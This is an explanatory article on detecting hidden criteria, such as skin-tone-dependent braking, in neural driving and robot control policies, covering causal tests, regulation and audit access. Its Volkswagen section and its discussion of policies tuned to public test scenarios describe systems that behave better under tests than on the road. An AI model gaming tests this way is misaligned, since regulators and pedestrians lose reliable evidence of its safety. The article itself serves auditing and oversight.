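# Detecting hidden decision criteria in split-second automated control policies

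## What does it mean for a control policy to use a hidden criterion?

A control policy is a function that turns sensor readings into an action, such as a steering angle, a braking force or the next movement of a gripper. In today's vehicles and robots, the function is usually a trained neural network that runs several times a second or faster. The conditions under which such a network brakes are encoded in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, rather than written down as rules. A single braking event leaves a log of inputs and outputs but no record of the reasons. Someone who suspects that a car brakes later for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones therefore can't check by reading a rule or questioning a driver.

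A decision criterion is any feature of the input whose value changes the action when everything else stays the same. Most criteria are desirable; a self-driving car, for example, should respond to its distance from a pedestrian. A criterion is hidden when no specification lists it and no single action is enough to reveal it. An engineer could in principle build one in deliberately, but the usual worry is that the policy learned it from the training data without anyone noticing.

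### Three policies that act in a fraction of a second

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and outputs a planned trajectory of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. The computation takes 99 milliseconds. The model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which means it builds on a language model, takes in images and outputs actions. It also writes out a short chain of reasons before the trajectory. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, reported that the ride-hailing company Bolt had picked Alpamayo to drive at least 25,000 cars in Europe, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027.

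Collision avoidance for drones is a much smaller problem. The ACAS Xu system uses seven numbers: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the system's own previous advisory. It outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, which *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) puts at 1.5 and 3 degrees per second. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), the reference version consists of five lookup tables of 944 megabytes each. That is a lot of memory for a small drone, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the tables at about half a megabyte per table. On a desktop computer, the networks took an average of 1.6 microseconds per advisory.

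Advisories in this family of systems typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), so the aircraft has time to turn. The system chooses the turn long before anyone could examine the choice, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) warns that a wrong turn could steer the aircraft toward the intruder. Boniol and colleagues found that five of the networks matched the tables they approximate in 92 to 99% of the situations that call for no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70% of those that call for a turn.

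A robot arm that follows written instructions is closer to the car. *VLALagBench* (2026) describes the common design, in which a vision-language model encodes the camera images and the instruction, and a second network predicts a batch of upcoming movements. The arm might carry out five movements from a batch of ten before a new prediction replaces the rest. Predicting in batches compensates for slow models. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) make 3 to 10 predictions a second, while industrial controllers expect at least 500 commands a second, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026). Each prediction then has to cover roughly 50 to 170 commands. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) points out that carrying out more of each batch makes the motion smoother but slows the reaction to changes. This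 complicates an audit, because a late response to a hand in the workspace may reflect something about the hand, or only when in the batch the hand appeared.

The possible hidden criteria differ a good deal across these systems. ACAS Xu has seven inputs, none of them about people, and an auditor can examine every one. Boniol and colleagues even inferred from the structure of their compressed tables that the time to loss of vertical separation has little influence on the advisory. A camera image has no such list of inputs, because skin tone, clothing and shop fronts arrive as pixels, mixed in with the brake lights.

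### Where the planner gets its information

Carmakers traditionally split driving among modules. One detects road users, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path, and a fourth turns the path into steering and braking. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this modular design gives each part a clear objective and makes failures relatively easy to interpret. Its weakness is the interfaces between modules, because planners may have to work from summaries that discard information in the original sensor data.

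Discarding information helps here because the planner cannot respond directly to what it never receives. If its only input is "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, walking at 1.4 metres per second", skin tone can affect its decisions only through errors made by the preceding module.

An end-to-end driving model has no such checkpoint, because engineers train the whole path, from camera images to planned trajectory, for the final driving task. InsideEVs reported that when Elon Musk demonstrated Tesla's FSD v12, he said it had no line of code for slowing at speed bumps, giving cyclists room or stopping at stop signs. The system had learned from videos of human driving.

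Guan and colleagues stress that many end-to-end models still keep internal maps or object representations, and count as end-to-end because training couples all their parts to the driving behaviour. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, describe planners that hold one internal vector for each perceived object, together with its position, speed and class. This resembles the modular system's tidy summary, but training shapes the vector, and nothing in the design prevents it from carrying other traces of the object's appearance.

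Some designs run a classical system and a learned one side by side. In NVIDIA's current architecture, each proposes a trajectory and an arbitration layer picks between them in real time, according to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (Nikkei Business, 2026). A hidden criterion in the learned system might then seldom affect how the vehicle drives. The criterion might also be in the arbitration layer, where a test of the learned network alone would miss it.

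### Learning from human drivers

The simplest way to train a driving policy is behaviour cloning, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes as ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of situation and action. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\,a_i\big),$$

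where $s_i$ is what the sensors recorded at moment $i$, $a_i$ is what the human driver did, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the gap between the policy's action and the driver's.

This formula does not distinguish a driver's good reasons from bad habits. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites US research in which drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians than to White ones, so that the Black pedestrians waited 32% longer. If drivers like these produced the training logs, and the images show who was waiting at the kerb, the policy that fits the logs best will also yield less often to Black pedestrians. A policy trained by imitation can also learn to rely on cues unrelated to people, which is a separate problem.

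A habit could enter this way, but that does not establish that any particular car has it. Encounters at crossings may be a small part of the logs, and a slight difference in yielding may be lost among larger fitting errors. Later reinforcement learning, which Alpamayo-R1 also goes through, could weaken or strengthen the habit, depending on what it rewards. Outsiders often cannot check the driving logs. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 but not the 80,000 hours of driving data behind them.

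### Three claims in one accusation

"The car discriminates by skin tone" can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that a self-driving car uses skin tone as a hidden criterion can mean three things. It can be a claim about group differences, that over some set of encounters the car brakes later on average for darker-skinned pedestrians. It can be a causal claim, that skin tone itself makes the difference, so the car would have acted differently in the same encounter with a lighter-skinned pedestrian. Or it can be a claim about representation, that one could infer the pedestrian's skin tone from the network's internal activity.

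Outcomes can differ between groups even when a decision doesn't depend on group membership. The textbook case is admissions at Berkeley, which Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) discuss in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Similarly, if darker-skinned pedestrians in a city crossed more often on fast, badly lit streets, a policy that ignored skin tone would still brake later for them on average. If they crossed mostly on slow streets instead, the effect of the street could cancel out a real effect of skin tone and leave the averages equal.

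More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, in general, no criterion computed from observed data alone can determine whether a protected attribute influences a prediction by an objectionable route, because different causal structures can produce identical data. A control policy is easier to test than a university's admissions process, where nobody can rerun a round with the applicants' sex switched. An auditor with access to the network can run it twice on the same scene, changing only the attribute in question.

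A control policy can represent a criterion without using it. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, split the internal activity of a small driving network into components and found groups of them that matched the route instruction (left, straight or right) with 98.3% accuracy. This match alone shows only that the information is present. To test whether the planner uses such components, they altered individual ones and measured how the planned path shifted.

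If changing skin tone changes a fixed network's output, something inside the network must also have changed, though perhaps in a form that no simple classifier can detect. The converse does not hold, because a network may encode skin tone as part of a general description of people's appearance and still plan exactly the same path when skin tone changes.

### The causal definition

The causal claim is the one that makes a feature a decision criterion, and it has an exact form. Let $s(a,z)$ be a scene in which feature $A$ has the value $a$ and $z$ stands for everything else: positions, speeds, light, street. The policy $\pi$ turns the scene into a planned trajectory. The effect of $A$ in that scene is

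$$\Delta_A(z)=\bar D\Big(\pi\big(s(a,z)\big),\ \pi\big(s(a',z)\big)\Big),$$

and $A$ is a decision criterion if $\Delta_A(z)$ is above zero for some realistic $z$. For the distance $\bar D$ between two trajectories, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, use

$$\bar D(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\lVert X_t-Y_t\rVert ,$$

the average gap in metres between the two planned positions, taken every tenth of a second from 0 to 2.5 seconds.

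Some planners draw random numbers while they compute, so identical inputs can give different plans. For these planners, $A$ is a criterion if $P(Y\mid do(A{=}a),z)$ differs from $P(Y\mid do(A{=}a'),z)$, where $Y$ is the action and $do$ means that someone sets the feature instead of waiting for it to occur. Yang and colleagues fixed the random seed of one such planner so that both members of each pair shared the same noise.

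Holding $z$, the rest of the scene, fixed isolates the policy's direct response to the feature. Kilbertus and colleagues define the absence of proxy discrimination by a similar equation, $P(R\mid do(P{=}p))=P(R\mid do(P{=}p'))$ for a prediction $R$ and a proxy $P$, but they let everything downstream of the proxy change with it. In their version, changing the neighbourhood may also change the width of the street. The direct response is the better quantity for auditing the policy itself, but the wrong one for judging whether a city's pedestrians end up equally safe.

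Kilbertus and colleagues concede that it is hard even to conceive of intervening on someone's race or gender, since these affect so much of a person's life. This philosophical objection mostly doesn't apply to a camera-based policy. The network receives pixels and no information about the person's life, so the auditor needs to change only how the person looks.

The formula has practical limits. An average over many scenes can hide an effect that is large in a few of them. $\bar D$ measures how far the plan moved but not whether the move helped the pedestrian, so an auditor also needs a directional measure, such as how much earlier or later braking starts. Large networks also react slightly to almost any pixel change, so an auditor can interpret a small $\Delta_A$ only by comparing it with the shift from a control edit that should not affect the action.

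### What a tenth of a second can do

Take a car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead. The brakes slow the car by 7 m/s². If braking begins after a delay $t$, the car needs

$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ the deceleration. The second term is 13.8 metres whatever the delay. After 0.4 seconds the car has already covered 5.6 metres, so it stops after 19.3, about 0.7 metres short of the pedestrian. After 0.5 seconds it has covered 6.9 metres and would need 20.7. It hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

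A delay of a tenth of a second turns no contact into an impact at 11 km/h because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, and the pedestrian is standing 0.7 metres before the point where the car would stop. Another tenth raises the impact speed to about 20 km/h.

Suppose the car brakes after 0.4 seconds for one pedestrian and after 0.5 for another because of their skin tone. The criterion affects braking in every encounter but rarely determines whether there is a collision. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away, the car stops with more than nine metres to spare in both cases. At 15 metres it hits both people, the first at about 28 km/h and the second at about 32. The car stops in time for the first and hits the second only within a 1.4-metre band of distances around 20 metres.

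The effect is also small on the trajectory measure. If the two delays appeared in two planned trajectories, $\bar D$ would be about 0.6 metres. In their test for avoidance, Yang and colleagues count a plan as having moved only if it shifts by at least 0.5 metres. An extra delay of 0.08 seconds would put $\bar D$ just below that threshold and still produce an impact at 9 km/h.

### A blind spot or a criterion

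A car can also lose a tenth of a second before planning begins. Tesla's cameras deliver 36 frames a second, according to InsideEVs, so a detector that needs three or four more frames to detect a dark-skinned pedestrian with confidence uses up the whole margin in the example. Yoldas and colleagues cite earlier work that found unequal miss rates in pedestrian-detection algorithms.

It makes no difference to the person in the road whether the car failed to detect them or detected them and braked late. $\Delta_A$ doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because in both a change of skin tone changes the action. The cases differ in mechanism. In a perception failure, the feature changes what the system perceives. When the criterion is in the planner, the system perceives the scene correctly and identically for both pedestrians but still acts differently. More training images of the people the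 detector misses may fix a perception failure, but they would do little for a planner that has copied a habit of not yielding.

In a modular car, an auditor can test whether a difference in how the car treats pedestrians comes from perception or planning by giving the planner each pedestrian's correct position and speed. If the difference disappears, perception caused it. End-to-end models have no clear point at which to supply this information. Yoldas and colleagues instead test vision-language models from the outside. They first ask the model whether the pedestrian means to cross and whether the car must stop, then compare its stopping decisions only in cases where it answered yes to both. This only partly rules out differences in perception, because a model can answer both questions correctly and still perceive one person less well than another.

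### When a difference is objectionable

Finding a hidden criterion does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Skin tone is an easy case because it is a protected attribute (a personal characteristic on which law or ethics restricts different treatment) and has no bearing on how a car should brake. Clothing is harder to judge because a dark coat makes a pedestrian less visible at night, which is a fair reason for a policy to respond to it. But clothing can also correlate with religion, sex or wealth, and a policy that responds to clothing then indirectly responds to those characteristics, with clothing as a proxy.

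*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) divides proxy discrimination into proxy capacity, the link between a feature and the protected attribute, and proxy use, the feature's effect on the output. An audit needs to establish both. For example, headscarves may correlate strongly with religion, but that correlation does no harm if the policy ignores headscarves. A policy that slows for reflective vests does use that feature, but it is probably not tracking religion. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistics, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that there is no single clear definition.

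Protected attributes cannot simply be listed as forbidden inputs, because some of them, such as age, can be good reasons to drive differently. A car should drive more carefully around children, for example. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts asked both for equal consideration of pedestrians and vehicle occupants and for driving that adapts to protect vulnerable road users. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Walking speed is plausibly a resolving variable. Few people would object if a car waited longer for an old man because he walks slowly, but walking speed would not justify giving him less room than a young man walking at the same pace. No measurement can determine which variables are resolving,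 so the auditor has to choose them, and defend the choice, before running the test.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. Waymo said that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo's defence covers what the car did after the child appeared. *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA is also asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and how the system is meant to behave around school zones. An audit that penalized every response to age would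 penalize extra caution near that school.

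## Which criteria do the rules forbid, and what can an auditor demand to see?

The German and EU rules for driverless vehicles expressly forbid treating people differently because of who they are in only one situation, when a crash will endanger somebody whatever the vehicle does. A car that yields less often to Black pedestrians, or brakes a tenth of a second later for them, would rarely be in that situation. General duties to drive safely and obey traffic law cover most of its driving.

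### The ban on weighing lives

The ban goes back to an ethics commission that the German transport ministry appointed in 2016. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 of the commission's 2017 report strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution). It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) write in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the commission's code largely reflects the German Constitutional Court's positions on human dignity, non-discrimination and equality before the law.

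Parliament made the rule binding in 2021 through Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. It requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that "does not factor in personal characteristics" (Kriebitz and colleagues' translation) when it faces an unavoidable alternative risk to human life. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), explains the clause with the same examples as the commission. Skin tone is not among them, but the list opens with *etwa* ("such as"), so the omission probably doesn't matter.

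The EU adopted almost the same wording a year later. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or in automated valet parking. It forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" in the event of an unavoidable alternative risk to human life. The clause appears in the chapter on emergency operation, and the chapter on normal traffic has no equivalent.

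The ban probably does not cover ordinary driving, because the German government justified the clause with dilemmas and the EU placed it under emergencies. A broader reading could include ordinary driving, since a car that passes between a cyclist and a pedestrian must give one of them less room, and each such pass might count as an unavoidable alternative risk. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that trajectory planning distributes risk in this way all the time.

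The verb is a bigger problem for an auditor. Both texts forbid a system that *provides for* weighting (*vorsieht* in German), and the German government had in mind sequences that engineers program in advance. That fits a car with a written rule for crashes, but nobody writes such a rule for an end-to-end driving model. Its manufacturer could truthfully declare that the design provides for no weighting and still sell a policy that had learned to weight. A court might instead read the verb as covering whatever the finished system does. Only this reading gives an auditor anything to test, because the first would be satisfied if a search of the source code found no such rule.

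The behavioural evidence would come from a swap. The auditor puts person $p$ on the left and person $q$ on the right, in a scene $s$ where the car can't avoid both, and then exchanges them. A policy $\pi$ that ignores who they are satisfies

$$\pi\big(s(p,q)\big)=\pi\big(s(q,p)\big),$$

apart from the small shifts that almost any change of pixels causes. A car that always swerves left passes this test, however poor a strategy that is. The auditor also has to show that no available trajectory would have missed both people. And a trained network has probably met very few scenes like this, so its behaviour in one of them may be a bad guide to the next.

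Approval doesn't necessarily involve any such test. According to the bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves a vehicle that meets the technical requirements and comes with the manufacturer's declaration of compliance. Where the authority cannot yet check a requirement, the declaration alone suffices for a transitional period. The government did not list these requirements, though the ban on weighting seems a likely one. On paper, the EU regulation goes further, because authorities may test any performance requirement and must use spot checks to verify that the manufacturer implements what its documents describe. But none of the scenarios listed in the regulation involves a car that must hit one of two people.

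### Braking and yielding on an ordinary day

For everyday driving the EU regulation sets minimum standards that hold for every pedestrian alike. One concerns people who step into the vehicle's path. The car must avoid them if the time to collision at that moment exceeds

$$\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\beta$ a deceleration of 6 m/s², $\rho$ a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and $\tau$ the 0.3 seconds that the brakes need to reach full force. At 50 km/h this comes to 1.41 seconds, or about 19.5 metres. The duty applies if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, and it holds regardless of environmental conditions, so a dark coat at night is no excuse.

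The car in the earlier example needs 19.3 metres to stop for one pedestrian and 20.7 for the other, so it meets the standard only for the first. A track test using a dummy that resembles the second pedestrian would reveal the failure, and nobody would have to prove discrimination.

A car that reacts faster can treat pedestrians differently by skin colour and still satisfy the formula. Suppose it brakes just as hard, but after 0.2 seconds for light-skinned pedestrians and 0.35 seconds for dark-skinned ones. It stops within 16.6 and 18.6 metres respectively, and both distances satisfy the formula. If someone suddenly steps out 17.5 metres ahead, the car stops short of a light-skinned person but hits a dark-skinned one at about 14 km/h. The regulation has a stricter clause for pedestrians already crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h, which requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid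 hitting them. That clause also sets a standard for each encounter and requires no comparison between encounters.

Yielding works similarly. The regulation requires compliance with national traffic rules, so a car that ignores a pedestrian's right of way breaks the law whoever the pedestrian is. Where the law doesn't require the car to stop, it can stop for one person and drive past the next without breaking any rule. An auditor could therefore find a large difference in waiting times between pedestrians and be unable to cite a clause that it violates.

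A blanket ban on responding to personal characteristics would conflict with other parts of the same regulation. The collision-avoidance strategy should take road users' vulnerability into account, and valet-parking systems must give special attention to children and prams. None of the regulation's 35 definitions covers "personal characteristic" or distinguishes it from vulnerability.

More general EU law adds little. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. But it exempts vehicles covered by type-approval law from nearly all such duties. Robot arms fall under machinery law, which excludes vehicles.

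### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, together with a Global Technical Regulation. There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Some treaties rely on approval by an authority before sale, and others leave room for manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, Regulation 185 remains a draft for six months and fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the framework would enter into force in roughly a month, which was premature for Regulation 185.

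According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules apply from SAE Level 3 upward, where the driver may look away but must take over on request. They do not cover assistance systems that a driver must supervise at all times, although those systems also determine when to brake.

The rules centre on a safety case rather than fixed tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The manufacturer makes a claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at crossings", and supports it with simulations, track tests and road trials. Its safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and handling risks, must pass an audit. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles in service by collecting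 and reporting data on how they perform.

A manufacturer could put "braking does not depend on skin tone" into its safety case and support it with matched pairs, or with a design that never passes a pedestrian's appearance to the planner. It is doubtful that the regulations require this. The summary of the technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists no duty about discrimination. The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) list none either, although they include a discussion of whether animals should count as road users. Summaries and minutes could easily leave out a single clause, so this is weak evidence that the regulations contain no such duty.

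The draft guidance comes closest to giving an assessor a basis for asking about differences between groups, though it adds no obligations of its own. In the version summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), tests should capture a sufficiently broad range of other road users' "real-world behaviours and characteristics". An assessor could reasonably ask whether that range included different skin tones, headscarves and wheelchairs. However, testing with varied pedestrians reveals a difference between groups only if somebody breaks the results down by group.

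The overall standard makes such a breakdown optional. It requires the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this comparison, and no single approach would be presumed better. In an invented example, careful humans cause 10 collisions per million encounters with every group of pedestrians, while a car causes 4 per million with 90% of pedestrians and 14 per million with the other 10%. The car's average is 5, half the human rate, but its collision rate with the smaller group is 40% higher than that of careful humans.

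Great Britain uses nearly the same standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles, meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the statement in June 2025, and full implementation of the Act is planned for the second half of 2027. The Act sets only the overall standard, so any requirement to consider safety separately for each group of road users would have to come from the statement.

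### What the vehicle records

An auditor looking for group differences in operating data would first ask for the logs. The German bill requires a driverless vehicle's keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including position, speed, acceleration, weather and software status. The keeper stores them on particular occasions, such as accidents, near-accidents and unplanned evasive manoeuvres. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand the data and may pass non-personal data to universities for research. The list doesn't include camera images or any description of the people nearby, so a researcher could learn where a car braked hard but not who it braked for.

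EU logs have a similar gap and less precise timestamps. The European Commission requires the system to record events such as the start of emergency operation or a detected collision, with timestamps accurate to within one second, which is ten times the delay in the example. The crash recorder adds vehicle data around a collision. A car that drives past someone waiting at the kerb may trigger no entry.

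Both lists protect privacy by leaving out details such as the apparent ethnicity of the people a robotaxi passes. Storing those details for every encounter would help an auditor but alarm almost everyone else. The practical alternative is to create the encounters deliberately, in which case what the audit can detect depends on what the auditor has access to.

### Four kinds of access

On a test track, the auditor examines the vehicle's complete system, including lenses, brakes and any arbitration layer between planners. Of the four settings, only this one would reveal a camera that underexposes dark skin in low sun. Track testing is slow, however, and the light changes between runs, dummies have to stand in for people, and small differences in approach speed can hide a delay of a tenth of a second.

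A simulator interface removes most of that noise. The auditor submits scenes and receives planned trajectories, so she can change one pedestrian's skin tone thousands of times while every other pixel stays the same. She can also test the fatal situations that the German and EU bans address. But the manufacturer usually operates the interface, and it could run a different software version from the one on the road or work out from her queries what she is testing. Artificial pedestrians may also fail to trigger a response that real ones would. The EU regulation partly addresses these problems by requiring an assessment of how credible the manufacturer's virtual test tools are.

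With the weights, the auditor can run her own copy of the network without the manufacturer watching. She can search systematically for the scene in which an attribute has the largest effect, read the network's internal activity, and switch components off to see whether the plan changes. For this she also needs the code that prepares the camera images and the code that turns the plan into steering.

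An auditor can examine the training data to see where a criterion might have come from. She can check whether the recorded drivers yielded less often to some pedestrians, or whether some groups hardly appear in the footage. She cannot infer from either pattern that the policy learned to yield less often to those pedestrians. These checks also require someone to label the pedestrians by apparent group, which is laborious, error-prone and legally delicate.

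The EU rules give an authority the first kind of access and part of the second. The information document that a manufacturer must file has headings for sensors, control units, maps, an outline of the software architecture and a simulation handbook, but none for weights or training data. An outside researcher has no comparable right to a test vehicle, and may have better access to a model whose developer published the weights, as NVIDIA did with Alpamayo 1, than to a car in use on public roads.

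### Volkswagen and the published test

In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on public roads in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which commissioned the work, had expected diesels sold in the US to do well. The two Volkswagens met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

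Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that its software recognised the official test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which closely tracked the published test procedure. The car ran its emission controls fully when these inputs matched the procedure and reduced them otherwise.

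Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a driving policy could also come to behave better in tests than on the road without anyone intending it. Developers check each version against the tests it will face and keep the versions that pass. The EU regulation publishes the crossing speeds of the pedestrians and cyclists in its tests, and manufacturers may use the scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, as guidance. Those scenarios are also public, and they use standard dummies in prescribed clothing. A network tuned on such scenes may brake promptly for the dummy and less promptly for people who look nothing like it.

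The researchers found the problem by measuring the same cars in two settings. An auditor could test a driving policy the same way, first in the published set-up and then on an unfamiliar street with dummies of varied skin tone and dress. A large gap between the two results would show that the official result doesn't carry over to the new setting, even if the cause was still unknown.

If test scenes are kept secret, a manufacturer can't easily contest a failure it can't reproduce, and other laboratories can't repeat the measurement. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and the pass mark before the test and the scenes afterwards. The draft UN guidance allows some surprise. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, assessors select the scenarios for confirmatory tests, and these may fall outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. But the assessors may start from the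 system description and the safety case, which the manufacturer wrote.

### When the software changes

Volkswagen's first remedy was a software update, for which it began recalling nearly 500,000 American cars in December 2014. When California's regulator tested the updated cars the following spring, they still exceeded the emissions limit on the road.

An audit of a trained policy measures one function with one set of weights. Further training adjusts many of those weights at once, so a change meant to improve merging on motorways can alter the response to pedestrians. Whether or not an audit found a bias in version 12, version 13 may behave differently. The old result is still relevant to past accidents and to deciding what to test next. Changes elsewhere in the system, such as new camera exposure settings or a new rule for choosing between two planners, can also create or remove a difference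 even if the planner's weights stay the same.

An auditor needs to know which software she tested. The EU regulation requires an identification number for the software relevant to approval, or a declared list of versions, and each logged event must show which software was running. But the manufacturer defines the number, and under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs updates, it has to change only when a modification leads to a new or extended approval. Two cars could therefore have the same number but different neural network weights. A cryptographic fingerprint of the complete software would be a safer label for an audit result, because it changes if even one bit of the software changes.

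An auditor with a simulator interface can easily repeat an audit after an update by running the stored scenes again and comparing the results. This is harder for observers at a street crossing, who need many encounters to detect a modest difference in yielding. They can't tell which software version a vehicle is running, and the fleet's software may change before they have seen enough encounters. The UN also hasn't settled how large an update must be to require a fresh assessment. In May 2026, the working group listed "system updates and thresholds" as a topic for future work.

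## What can be learned by watching how the vehicle behaves?

Anyone can stand at a crossing and note which cars stop for whom, without access to the cars' software. Researchers have done this with human drivers, who also decide in a fraction of a second and can't reliably report why. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with automated cars, so the studies of human drivers are the best available template.

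### Six men at a crosswalk in Portland

The finding that Black pedestrians wait 32% longer comes from an experiment by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*. They recruited three Black and three White men in their twenties, matched for height and build, and dressed them all in grey long-sleeved T-shirts and khaki trousers. The men took turns at a marked mid-block crosswalk in downtown Portland, Oregon, where no driver would slow down to turn. A team member cued each man to reach the kerb as the first cars from the previous traffic light passed a mark about 300 feet away. The pedestrian turned slightly towards the traffic, tried to make eye contact, and stayed on the kerb until a driver clearly yielded.

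Two observers, hidden from the drivers, recorded whether the first car stopped, how many cars passed and how long the man waited. Each man crossed 15 times, and the team discarded two of the 90 trials because of missing data. The remaining 88 trials involved 168 drivers, although the journal version (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015) reports 173.

Black men waited 9.79 seconds on average and White men 7.40. On average, about two cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with one for a White man. The first car stopped for 55.6% of the White men and 48.8% of the Black men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the disparity came from the cars behind the first. At least two cars passed in 45.2% of the Black men's trials and 22.2% of the White men's, perhaps because drivers copied the car in front. Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped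 into the crosswalk, so the experiment measured courtesy, which the law does not require of automated cars either.

The study's main weakness is that it used only six walkers. The reported significance levels were calculated as if the 88 crossings were independent evidence about race, but race varied only between the six men. They can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every Black man had a longer average wait than every White man, a random division would produce that pattern one time in 20. If one of the men looked less eager to cross, his effect on drivers would be hard to distinguish from an effect of race.

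Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, repeated the experiment with new walkers, including women, on another Portland street before and after the city painted a crosswalk there. Before the crosswalk was painted, the first car stopped in only 9 of 319 trials, too few to show much difference between groups. Afterward, some driver yielded in 396 of 409 trials. The first car stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians, but average waits barely differed. The first experiment had found roughly the reverse, a difference in waits but no clear difference in first stops.

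The clearest difference concerned where the cars stopped. The city had painted a stop line about ten feet before the crossing, and drivers who yielded to Black men stopped beyond it in 71% of trials, compared with 48% for White men. (The result for Black women rests on a single person, because the others dropped out.)

The two experiments make it likely that race affects how some drivers behave, but they found the effect in different parts of that behaviour. An auditor who records several outcomes and reports whichever one differs will eventually find a difference, so she should name the main outcome before the first run. NITC, the transport research institute that funded both studies, reports that others have since replicated the work elsewhere and that Seattle's transport department is extending it.

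### Replacing the driver with a policy

The same design would work for automated cars. On public roads, an auditor could wait for robotaxis to come by, or order rides that take them past the crossing. On a test track, she could use dummies, which, unlike the Portland walkers, can step in front of a moving car. She could also change only the dummy's face and hands, keeping its clothes, height and gait the same. The dummy has to look like a person to the car's cameras, and to its radar and lidar (laser ranging) if the car has them. She would need several faces for each skin tone, since a single pair of faces would bring back the problem of the six men.

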